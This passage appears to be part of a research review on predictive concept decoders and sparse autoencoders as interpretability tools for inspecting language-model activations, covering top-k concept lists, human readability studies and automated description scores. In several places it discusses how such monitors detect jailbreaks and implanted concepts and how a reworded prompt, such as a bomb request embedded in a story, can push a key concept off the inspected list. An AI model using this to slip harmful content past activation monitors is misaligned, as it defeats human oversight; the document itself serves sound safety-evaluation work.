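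A method that compresses a document without seeing the question can still prepare for the wrong questions. *VarRate* (2026) examines methods that shrink the internal state a language model stores after reading a long document. Two methods that normally use the question to decide what to keep lost between 11 and 15 points on a set of reading tasks when they had to compress without it. A third method, designed for unknown questions, lost the most, 21.68 points. It works by estimating what future questions will look like, and *VarRate* links the loss to that estimate.

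One remedy is to optimise compression for a wider range of questions. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes methods that do this using questions a language model writes about the document. It also cites a case in which such questions added little to a method that already compressed documents by having the model repeat the original text.

Some evidence suggests that the PCD's list is useful beyond web text. Huang and colleagues tested decoders on what the subject model assumed about users' gender and age, after leaving both attributes out of the finetuning data. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, the PCD did about as well as a LatentQA decoder that read the full activations.

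They also replaced the PCD's encoder with one from an SAE and kept it fixed while the decoder trained. This version did poorly. An SAE's encoder doesn't receive the question either, so the PCD's list was useful here because its encoder was trained together with the decoder, not because the question was hidden.

### Useful to the decoder, legible to a person

A signal can be useful for many questions without matching any idea that people have. Suppose there are three independent facts, users ask about each equally often, and the list can hold only one yes/no signal. Sending one of the facts gives an average accuracy of 67%, since the decoder is always right about that fact and right half the time about the other two. Sending "at least two of the three are true" gives 75%, because each fact agrees with the majority three times out of four.

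The majority signal is more general because it helps equally with all three questions. But if the three facts are that the user is a nurse, the message is in French and the request is about money, the signal means "at least two of these are true", which nobody would recognise as a concept.

If the list instead had room for all four facts in the earlier example, the encoder could send a ready-made answer to each question. That list would be general over the training questions, but it would explain no more than an answer sheet does. Questions must greatly outnumber places on the list before the encoder has to look for facts that several answers share. The limit of sixteen concepts per token is looser than it sounds, because each concept also has a numerical strength and a prompt has many tokens.

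The word "must" in the original argument applies to the best possible encoder, and trained networks often fall short of that. Jethani and colleagues (2021) show such a shortfall using artificial data in which one variable decides which of two formulas produces the label. The best selector should never pick that variable, because its choice of the other variables already reveals which formula applies. But one method they tested picked it in 38% to 47% of cases, which they attributed to incomplete training. The failure happened to improve the explanation, but a trained encoder could equally well fall short of the generality that the argument predicts.

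The PCD seems to have been far from its optimum early in training. Replacing the bottleneck with the full activations at test time improved the decoder's answers about users after 18 million tokens of pretraining, but made them worse after 36 million. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder was getting better at passing on relevant information.

Huang and colleagues answer the worry about meaning by drawing on assistance games, in which one player's task is to help another reach a goal. In these terms, the encoder is an assistant that learns concepts the decoder can use. Training would make the concepts legible to people if the decoder were a person, but in a PCD they are legible to a language model, which Huang and colleagues call "a (very rough) proxy for the human".

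The proxy has some merit. The decoder starts as a model trained on human text and receives the concepts where it would normally receive words, so it may find concepts that resemble familiar words easier to use than arbitrary patterns. The adapter also changes relatively little of the model, which may limit how far the decoder can drift from how it originally used language.

But the decoder can also use information that a person can't, such as sums of vectors and exact strengths, and it has millions of training tokens in which to adapt to the encoder. The representations of networks trained together can come to match each other without matching those of people or other networks. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured which images each of their networks represented as similar. These similarities correlated at 0.98 between sender and receiver, but at only 0.33 with the similarities in the image features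 that both networks started from. Some images that look alike to people, such as two pictures of avocados, ended up with very different representations in the networks.

Denamganaï describes this as a problem of coordinating with a new partner, because a speaker trains with one listener and then has to inform another. A low loss with the original decoder doesn't show that a person will understand the list. A decoder that received only the written descriptions of the active concepts would be a closer stand-in for a person, because it would have to work from the same words a person would read.

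Under the assistance-game reading, Huang and colleagues write, linear directions work because they give a compressed summary that people can inspect and the decoder can elaborate on, not because they are the "true" structure of neural representations. A concept can therefore be useful in a PCD even if it isn't a unit that the subject model computes with.

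## How keeping only the top k concepts helps inspection, and what it drops

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the PCD paper, holds that sparse features in general are valuable because people can inspect them. If the same is true of a PCD's concepts, a concept list should be judged by what a reader can do with it.

### What a fixed budget gives an inspector

With k = 16, an inspector knows in advance that no token has more than 16 active concepts. An SAE trained with a penalty on its scores has no such limit. The penalty tends to reduce the number of active concepts, but an unusual token can still have far more than the average.

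The other 32,752 concepts are exactly zero after selection. The decoder's input at that token is a sum over the 16 selected concepts, so the others contribute nothing to it. If a concept for explosives is missing from every token's list, the decoder did not learn about the bomb from that concept. An inspector of a LatentQA decoder can't rule anything out this way, because the full activation has some score for every direction. A zero is weaker evidence about the subject model, which may represent explosives strongly enough for its own computation but too weakly for the encoder's top 16.

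An inspector can also look concepts up one at a time. Each concept keeps the same direction for every prompt, so it needs only one description, and Huang and colleagues generated descriptions for the whole dictionary. But concepts can behave differently in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a test of whether the joint effect of several SAE concepts equals the sum of their separate effects. The test keeps or removes groups of concepts, holds the rest of the activation fixed, and measures how the model's response changes. The joint effect may differ from the sum because later computation can make concepts reinforce or suppress one another. A PCD's decoder could combine concepts in the same way, so "bridge" and "game" together might suggest cards when neither does alone.

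### How much there is to read

At sixteen entries per token, a prompt of a hundred tokens has 1,600 entries. The jailbreak in which three characters tell a story is about 160 words long, so its list has more than 2,500. Some will repeat, but nobody is likely to read them all.

The list of concepts therefore has to be shortened, and the ranking method affects which ones a reader sees. Suppose "explosives" scores 9 on one token and is inactive on the rest, while "storytelling" scores 2 on each of forty tokens. "Explosives" ranks first by highest score, but "storytelling" ranks first by total, 80 to 9. With either method, a reader who sees only the top few concepts may miss one that the decoder used.

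Tools for browsing SAE concepts let users sort the concepts themselves. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a table that users can rank and filter, which shows each concept's activation rate, its error rate and the text that activates it most. In the user study, each participant attended a two-hour video call that included a tutorial, practice and 30 minutes of exploring a news classifier. *ConceptViz* (2025) reports a study of a similar tool with 12 participants, all computer science students who had already taken part in language model research. Most of the larger studies of how people use explanations are about other kinds of model.

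### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well people cope with longer concept lists. They recruited 125 people online and showed each person ten photographs that a model had classified by type of scene. Three groups received explanations built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed" or "sofa". Participants in these groups marked which concepts were present in the photograph, and the software used their marks to compute a score for each of four scene types. The participants then guessed which type the model had chosen. A fourth group received example images for each type instead of concepts.

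| Explanation | Present concepts that participants recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists took more time and led people to overlook more concepts, without helping them guess what the model had done. The differences in correct guesses were much smaller than the variation between participants, whose scores had standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

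Participants also chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how many of the model's predictions each explained correctly. Most (82%) preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. That limit is based partly on preference, since nobody in the study had to work with more than 32 concepts. The researchers add that developers debugging a model may accept more complexity than the lay participants did.

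These participants spent between 1.4 and 2.2 seconds on each concept. At that speed, 1,600 entries would take roughly 40 to 60 minutes. A PCD would make part of the work easier, because the encoder has already determined which concepts are active. But a PCD description such as "mentions of legal or formal contexts, circumstances of responsibility" is much harder to understand than "bed".

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants used sets of if-then rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367; most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. Each extra line of rules added about one second to response time, and each newly defined concept added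 about six. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and referred to it by name than when they wrote out its definition in place.

This is discouraging for concept dictionaries, in which every entry is a defined term that the reader has to look up. At six seconds each, the 16 entries for a single token would take more than a minute and a half. (The study tested at most five new concepts, so this is an extrapolation.)

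More complex explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to be both accurate and fast, so difficulty showed up as extra time. However, in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 participants worked out by hand what a model would predict, and they made more mistakes when this took more operations.

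### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

People who understand a model better don't necessarily notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

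Participants who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. The model's price was far too high for one test apartment with three bathrooms but only one bedroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

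The reason seems to be information overload. In the last experiment, the difference essentially disappeared for participants who received a note that the apartment was unusual. In another experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Someone inspecting a PCD might likewise do better by reading the prompt and forming an expectation before looking at the decoder's answer and the concepts.

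In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) found that concepts can help people catch a model's errors. In their first study, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate. The CBM that assisted them used only six concepts, such as time pressure and a request to reply, and correctly classified eight of the ten emails each person saw. Participants were right 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between the last two figures wasn't statistically significant. But when the model was wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

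That benefit is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). From this study and a second one about identifying sparrows, Bogani and colleagues conclude that CBMs help when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people change concept values to see what happens.

A PCD's concepts are harder to check than an email classifier's. Anyone can reread an email to see whether it puts the recipient under time pressure, but a PCD's concept describes an activation, and the reader has only the prompt to compare it with. If "legal contexts" is active but the prompt never mentions the law, the concept may be a mistake, or it may be the kind of unstated inference that the PCD is meant to reveal.

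A short list can also contain the wrong concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore measure precision as well as sparsity in CBMs for images. Sparsity is the share of concepts that are inactive, and precision is the share of active concepts that are present in the image. If a model lists five attributes of a bird and only two are correct, its precision is 40%, however sparse the list. They found that CBMs often achieved high accuracy by using concepts that helped to tell the classes apart but were not in the image, which lowered their precision. Clarity, their combined measure of sparsity, precision and accuracy, matched people's trust in the models better than the standard measures did.

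By this definition, a PCD's sparsity is 99.95% at every token, whatever its concepts mean. Its precision is unknown because nobody has labelled activations with the concepts they contain, and any estimate would depend on the quality of the descriptions.

In the PCD experiments, Huang and colleagues used the language model GPT-5-mini to judge whether the decoder's answers revealed a jailbreak, a hidden hint or an implanted concept. They scored the concept descriptions with another model, which tried to predict from each description where the concept would be active. The experiments did not test human readers, so the claim that people can inspect a PCD's concepts rests on the small size of each token's list and on automated scores.

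### Choosing k

The human studies support short lists, but they might give the decoder too little information. In short training runs on 18 million tokens, Huang and colleagues found that a larger k improved the concepts' interpretability scores at most slightly. SAEs trained on the same web text improved much more when k rose from 16 to 50.

The training objective may explain the difference. SAEs trained to preserve the subject model's output probabilities, rather than its activations, also gained less from a larger k. Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction-based objectives can capture the relevant information with fewer active concepts, though they may also stop improving earlier as k grows.

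A larger k gives the reader more to inspect, but an automated score for each concept can't measure that added work. Going from 16 to 50 concepts per token might leave every description as accurate as before, but the list for a hundred-token prompt would grow from 1,600 entries to 5,000. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger k comes "at the cost of degraded human interpretability".

A PCD trained with k = 16 can miss concepts that matter for a particular question. Raising k to 32 at test time improved the decoder's recognition of jailbreaks, which suggests that some useful concepts rank just below the cut-off.

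### How a rival can push a concept off the list

Whether top-k selection keeps a concept depends on how its score compares with the others. In the following made-up example, k is 16 and fifteen other concepts have higher scores, so only one place is left.

| Concept | Score for the original prompt | After TopK | Score for a reworded prompt | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 0 |
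| Storytelling | 2.29 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The explosives concept scores 2.31 in both prompts. In the reworded prompt, however, the storytelling concept's score rises by 0.04 and it takes the last of the top k places, so the explosives concept's contribution drops from 2.31 times its column to zero. If the reworded prompt describes the same bomb inside a more elaborate story, the decoder may lose the most important information.

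A reader of the final list can't distinguish the 17th-ranked concept from one with no support, since both have a value of zero. An auditor with access to the encoder can, because it computes all 32,768 scores before discarding most of them. Listing the next few concepts after the top 16, and marking them as not passed to the decoder, would reveal near misses without changing the decoder's input.

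Another option is to give each concept its own threshold, as some SAEs do. A concept is then active whenever its score passes that threshold, even if many other concepts score higher. But the number of active concepts is no longer fixed, so there is no guaranteed limit on how many an inspector has to read.

### Rare concepts and paraphrases in GPT-2

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the PCD's authors, measured how often concepts disappear when a text is reworded. They trained top-k SAEs on activations from the small language model GPT-2, had GPT-4o paraphrase a set of texts, and checked by hand that the paraphrases kept the meaning. A concept's sensitivity is the probability that a concept active on the original text is also active on a paraphrase.

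The losses were concentrated among rare concepts, those active on 0.5% to 5% of a sample of activations. To find the cause, Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied k and dictionary size separately and trained three SAEs for each combination. The table gives averages over the dictionary sizes. A text has a near-tie if the scores just above and just below the cut-off differ by less than 0.01.

| k | Sensitivity of rare concepts | Texts with a near-tie at the cut-off |
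|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

At k = 128, a rare concept was about as likely to disappear as to remain. Dictionary size made little difference, as average sensitivity stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 when the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 concepts. Raising k also cut the reconstruction error in the largest dictionary from 1.35 to 0.89, so an SAE can improve on this usual measure while its rare concepts become less reliable.

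How far a concept's score was above the cut-off was a good predictor of whether the concept would disappear after paraphrasing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues sorted active concepts into eight groups by this distance. In the group closest to the cut-off, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

In one example, the original text describes the band BIGBANG as an entity that "transcends language", and the paraphrase describes it as surpassing language barriers. One concept ranked last of the 128 kept for the original text, 0.022 above the cut-off, and fell to 155th for the paraphrase. Examples like this show a change in ranking but not necessarily the loss of an active concept, because at k = 128 even a concept in the top k can have a negative score, which these SAEs set to zero anyway.

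To reduce the losses, Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss:

L_rank = λ × average of max(0, γ − (aᵢ(x′) − B)), over the concepts i active on the original text x

Here aᵢ(x′) is the score of concept i on the paraphrase x′, and B is a smooth average of the scores of the eight concepts just below the paraphrase's cut-off. The constants are λ = 0.004 and γ = 0.01. The term penalises a concept that was active on the original text only if its score on the paraphrase is less than B + 0.01.

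On texts not used to choose the method or its settings, this repair raised the sensitivity of rare concepts by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, at k = 128, and hardly changed reconstruction. It worked less well on other models, with a gain of 1.7 points on a small Qwen model and a loss of 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B. A more obvious remedy is to train for a wider gap at the cut-off. On GPT-2, this made near-ties half as common, but it also quadrupled reconstruction error, reduced the share of the dictionary in use from 97% to 73%, and made rare concepts less stable.

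### What the GPT-2 results imply for k = 16

A PCD keeps far fewer concepts per token than these SAEs, which should help. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also trained an SAE with k = 16. Its rare concepts had a sensitivity of 0.795, and only 3.7% of texts had a near-tie. But this was a single run, and the dictionary had only 768 concepts, compared with the PCD's 32,768. Its medium-frequency concepts also had a sensitivity of only 0.519.

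A small k can also look more reliable than it is. Suppose a concept has the 40th highest score for a text and the 140th highest for its paraphrase. With k = 128, the concept is on the first list but not the second, so it counts as lost, while with k = 16 it is on neither list and the change isn't counted. A shorter list may therefore be more stable mainly because it leaves out borderline concepts. That helps an inspector who wants every entry to mean something, but not one who is looking for a faint sign of danger.

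Huang, Jiang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text and then selected the top k once, whereas a PCD selects the top k at each token. A concept that narrowly misses at one token may therefore be selected at another. A PCD's concepts also come from a different training objective, which could make near-ties more or less common. The GPT-2 figures show that top-k lists can be fragile, but they don't give a loss rate for PCDs.

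A concept's disappearance can also be correct. For instance, the PCD's concept for the words "purse" and "handbag" should switch off when a paraphrase replaces them with "bag". The failures that matter involve concepts with broader descriptions, such as "violence".

An auditor could test any important finding by rewording the prompt several times and running the encoder on each version. A concept that stays active in every version is better evidence than one that appears once, ranked 16th.

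### What a list of concepts leaves out

Even a stable list of correct concepts can leave the subject model's state unclear. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding out which concepts a system is using from finding out its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is large". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument.

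A list of active concepts doesn't determine which proposition the system is representing. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts for killing and for humans are both active. It might be representing an order to kill people or an order not to. A concept for negation would help only if the list also showed what it applied to.

It is also hard to tell from the list who did what to whom. Suppose the subject model has just processed "The nurse warned the guard", and the concepts for nurse, guard and warning are active at the last token. The same three concepts would fit "The guard warned the nurse". The decoder receives the tokens' vectors in order, which offers some clues. But an activation in a middle layer already combines information from earlier tokens, and the 16 entries for one token are neither ordered nor linked to each other.

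A dictionary could get round this with a separate concept for every possible event, but it would need too many. With 100 kinds of people and 50 actions that one can do to another, there are 100 × 99 × 50 = 495,000 possible events, about fifteen times the number of concepts in the PCD. Far fewer concepts are needed if they include a role, such as "nurse as the one acting", since 250 would cover all the people and actions. But these only work for one event at a time. If the nurse warned the guard and the doctor thanked the patient, the list would contain two people acting, two actions and two people acted upon, which could be combined into two events in four different ways.

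The top k concepts also don't show a model's attitudes. Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether an AI system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal, and a concept for war could be active in both cases. Similarly, concepts for bombs and instructions might be active whether a model is about to comply with a dangerous request or refuse it. When Llama refuses such requests, the active concept for legal contexts could mean that it treats liability as a reason to refuse, that it recognises the request as illegal, or merely that it is preparing to write in a formal style.

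The decoder answers in full sentences, so it can state attitudes that no entry on the list describes. If it answers that the assistant is worried about legal liability, the worry might come from a pattern in the concepts and their strengths that the descriptions don't capture, or the decoder may be guessing how "legal contexts" relates to a refusal. A person who reads the 16 entries can confirm that legal concepts are present, but can't confirm from them that the assistant is worried.

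A PCD's list would miss some attitudes no matter how many concepts it kept, because a PCD receives only activations. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those a system holds without using them, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that activations encode a neural network's active attitudes and weights encode its inactive ones. A goal that plays no part in processing the current prompt would therefore not appear in the list.

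Huang and colleagues propose replacing the unordered set of concepts with a bottleneck that includes the missing relations. The encoder could output concepts with the relations between them, including which concept fills which role, or it could output whole propositions. An entry might then look like warned(nurse, guard) or wants(user, build(bomb)). They also suggest a multi-token encoder, which would help when an event's parts are spread across a sentence.

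The PCD's training objective gives some reason to think such an encoder could learn to tell attitudes apart. A text whose narrator wants a war tends to continue differently from one whose narrator fears it, so an encoder that marked this difference would help the decoder predict what comes next. The label "wants" would still need testing, as the descriptions of single concepts do, because the encoder could use that position for anything that improves prediction.

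Structured entries could also be harder to read. One formula might replace several concepts, but the reader would have to understand each concept in it and how they fit together. Huang and colleagues consider these extensions worthwhile only as far as they help people understand the subject model. Testing whether they do would require a study with human readers, which has not been done for the PCD itself.

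## How concepts get their descriptions, and what the scores show

A PCD's dictionary has 32,768 concepts, too many to describe by hand. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a researcher describe 100 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's neurons (units inside each layer, not entries of the activation vector), which took about 3.6 minutes each. At that pace, describing the PCD's dictionary would take nearly 2,000 hours. They also built an automated pipeline that costs about five cents per neuron, and Huang and colleagues used it to describe every concept in the PCD.

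### From texts to a description and a score

The pipeline first runs the subject model over a large collection of texts and keeps the passages in which a concept reaches its highest values. A language model, the explainer, receives 10 to 20 of these passages with the most active tokens marked and proposes a description of what they have in common. Choi and colleagues collected 25 proposals for each neuron.

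A second model, the simulator, tests each proposal on new passages. It is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to predict from the description and the passage alone how active the neuron is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the real values:

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² )

Here xₜ and yₜ are the real and predicted values at token t, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The sums run over all the tokens in 25 passages: the 20 in which the neuron is most active and 5 random ones. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

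Descriptions proposed for the same neuron can score very differently. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, a description about technical information or official documents scored 0.01, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The best description, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", scored 0.86. Picking the best of 25 descriptions could inflate the scores, but when Choi and colleagues rescored the descriptions of 100 neurons on fresh passages, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

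The method goes back to 2023, when OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Choi and colleagues' descriptions averaged 0.61 on their 100 neurons, against 0.55 for the researcher's own. Both averages depend heavily on the simulator. When a larger Llama model did the simulating without special training, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. A PCD's scores are therefore comparable with those of an SAE that went through the same pipeline, but not with scores from elsewhere.

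### What a high score establishes

If a concept's description scores well, someone who knows the description can roughly predict where the concept is most active. An auditor needs at least that much, but the description may still be too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a concept that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its description is "the word 'stop'". In the 20 passages where the concept is most active, nearly every "stop" follows one of those two words, and the five random passages may not contain "stop" at all, so predictions based on this description are almost perfect.

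In ordinary text they would be much worse. If only one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", the description wrongly predicts activity nine times out of ten, and the correlation falls to about 0.32, the square root of one tenth. An auditor who relied on this description would also miss the negation.

Scoring mainly on the passages where a concept is most active causes a second problem for a PCD. A concept is listed if it is among the 16 highest at a token, even if its value there is far below its own maximum. The "Jeff" and "Luis" concepts, which were active for a supposedly male user whose question contained neither name, are probably an example. Both descriptions could be accurate for the concepts' most active passages without making clear what the concepts represent in that question. The descriptions were more helpful in a matching example with a female user, where they mentioned words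 such as "girl" and "she". Choi and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activity that their descriptions may not cover.

They also warn that the simulator may stop being a good stand-in for a person. During training, it can learn links between descriptions and activity that no human reader would see, and then give high scores to descriptions that people find unhelpful.

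### How the PCD's encoder scored

Huang and colleagues scored a random sample of 400 concepts and reported the average. Because this average doesn't show whether the dictionary lacks something important, they also measured coverage, using the user attributes in SynthSys. For each attribute, they set up a yes/no task with equal numbers of both answers, such as telling married users from others. They tried to solve each task with a single concept, answering "yes" whenever the concept's value passed a threshold. Coverage is the accuracy of the best concept on examples not used to set the threshold.

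The coverage measure doesn't use the descriptions. If the "Jeff" concept were the best detector of male users, the dictionary would count as covering gender, even though nobody could find that concept by searching the descriptions for "male".

Both measures improved with more pretraining data and then levelled off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens. These runs included the extra loss term that revives dead concepts. Without it, coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues chose the 72-million-token version for their other experiments.

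With fewer than 36 million tokens of training text, the PCD's concepts had better description scores than those of SAEs trained on the same text, whether the SAEs kept 16 or 50 concepts per token (k = 16 or k = 50). With more text, the SAEs with k = 50 overtook the PCD, mostly because the PCD stopped improving. The SAEs with k = 16 improved at a similar rate to the PCD, which also kept 16 concepts per token. The SAEs that overtook the PCD therefore list about three times as many concepts for each token, which matters if a person has to read them.

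Comparing the methods at equal token counts, however, favours the PCD, because PCD training uses far more compute per token than ordinary SAE training. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU, so an SAE can easily be trained on more data than the PCD received.

### Hybrids that locate the plateau

Unlike an ordinary SAE, a PCD has a trained decoder, predicts text instead of activations, and predicts what comes later instead of what is at the current token. Huang and colleagues built two hybrids to find out which difference caused the plateau.

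The hybrids rebuild activations as an SAE does, but their training measures the effect of the rebuilt activation on the subject model's output. The subject model first processes a passage normally, which gives a probability p(w) for each possible next token w. It then processes the passage again with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals at layer 15, which gives new probabilities p′(w). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

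KL(p, p′) = Σ p(w) log( p(w) / p′(w) ), summed over all possible next tokens

This value is zero if the replacement doesn't change the output, even if the rebuilt activation is a poor match for the original. One hybrid compares the probabilities at the tokens whose activations it replaced, and the other compares them at the 16 tokens that follow.

| Method | What it learns to match | At which tokens | Trained decoder model | Early plateau |
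|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, k = 50 | Activations | Current | No | No |
| First hybrid | Subject model's output | Current | No | Yes |
| Second hybrid | Subject model's output | Later | No | Yes |
| PCD | Web text | Later | Yes | Yes |

The first hybrid has no trained decoder model and doesn't look ahead, yet it levelled off too, so neither feature is needed for the plateau. The likely cause is that the last three methods are all trained to get the text or its probabilities right. Huang and colleagues suggest that this goal may be too easy, so the encoder gets little further guidance once it has learned the most useful information. If they are right, training on prediction, which distinguishes a PCD from an SAE, also limits how describable the PCD's concepts become. The hybrids' coverage was even worse than the PCD's as the data increased.

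### Looking up a concept that researchers put there

Usually nobody knows which concepts an activation contains. To get around this, Huang and colleagues used 58 concepts from an earlier experiment on Claude, such as oceans and betrayal. For each concept, they took the difference between the activations for a paragraph about it and a paragraph about something else, which gave them a direction for the concept. They then found the 16 encoder directions that had the largest dot products with this direction, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the descriptions of those encoder directions were relevant to the concept.

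Both the PCD and the best SAE reliably had at least one related concept among the 16. The SAE had more directly relevant concepts, and Huang and colleagues conclude that "standard SAEs may still be the best concept dictionary" for studying activations. But the PCD's decoder did poorly on questions about users when paired with a frozen SAE encoder, so the dictionary that is easier for a person to search may not be the one that works best for the decoder.

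The paper gives randomly chosen examples of the PCD's descriptions with the judge's ratings.

| Concept to find | What the PCD's description mentions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans | "Seaw" or "The Sea" | Directly relevant |
| Xylophones | "Cowbell", ringing sounds and events | Related |
| Deserts | "sun", "sunshine", "sunny" | Related |
| Information | Website names such as "DocFetch.org" in citations | Related |
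| Dog | The characters "(s" before "Worms" | Unrelated |
| Betrayal | "functionality" or "features" of web services | Unrelated |

Even the relevant descriptions are mostly about particular words and spellings. The judging was also fairly lenient, since a person who saw "sunny" on a list would be unlikely to think of deserts.

### Partly random dictionaries

An accurate description of a concept does not establish that the concept plays a part in the subject model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the usual measures depend on an SAE having learned anything meaningful. An SAE's encoder directions determine when each concept is active, and the SAE adds up its decoder directions to rebuild the activation. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with versions in which one of these two sets of directions stayed random. In one version, the decoder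 directions could move only slightly from their random starting points.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder directions random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test measures how well the single best concept classifies texts, for example by sentiment or topic. Random guessing would score 0.5. The test closely resembles the PCD's coverage measure. With tens of thousands of concepts to choose from, some will match a given attribute by chance, so good coverage could be partly due to the size of the dictionary.

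The causal editing test copies concept values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat Parisians as French speakers.

The version with decoder directions near random is the most surprising. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means an identical direction. The chance that a random direction in n dimensions comes that close to a particular true concept is at most

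exp(−n × 0.8² / 2)

For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this chance is about 10⁻³²⁰, and it remains negligible even with 73,728 tries, one for each concept in the dictionary. Yet this version equalled the fully trained SAE at causal editing and came close in explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues infer that an SAE can perform well by combining nearly random directions effectively, without finding the true ones.

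No single partly random version matched the trained SAE on everything, though. The main comparison for probing (0.69 against 0.72) uses one version, and the one for causal editing uses another. Across 30 comparisons with different models, layers and SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. So training usually helps, but by less than one would expect if these tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's own concepts.

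### What the baselines imply for description scores

Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions differently from Choi and colleagues. One copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of the concept, and another used it to judge which of 100 passages activated the concept. The score is the share of passages it judged correctly. Half of the passages activated the concept, so guessing gives 0.5. Trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87.

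This near-tie is only limited evidence against a PCD, because a description covers when a concept is active, which depends on the encoder. The version that nearly tied had random constraints only on its decoder, so its encoder could train freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of concepts scored above 0.7. An early comparison, *autointerp finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, also found that learned directions got better description scores than random ones. The PCD's encoder starts from random directions and its scores rise with training data, so training probably improves on a random encoder too. One could measure the improvement by keeping the PCD's encoder directions random, training everything else and scoring the result.

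*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on the activations of language models with random weights got description scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still produces different activations for different words, so an SAE can find a direction for "purse" or "jeans" that can be described accurately. Many of the PCD's concepts also follow particular words, so their scores are weak evidence that the encoder has found anything the subject model learned.

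The good results of top-k selection on artificial data also don't provide strong support for the PCD. In the easier test, where all true directions were equally common, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of them and the three other designs recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the strict cap on active concepts, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. In the more realistic test, top-k SAEs recovered 43% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. On real activations, partly random top-k SAEs again did about as well as trained ones, which suggests that the advantage comes from the artificial setup.

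Missing a rare concept is a serious failure for a safety tool. Scoring 400 concepts from the dictionary cannot detect this failure, because the sample includes only concepts the encoder learned. The coverage measure can detect it, but only for attributes of users.

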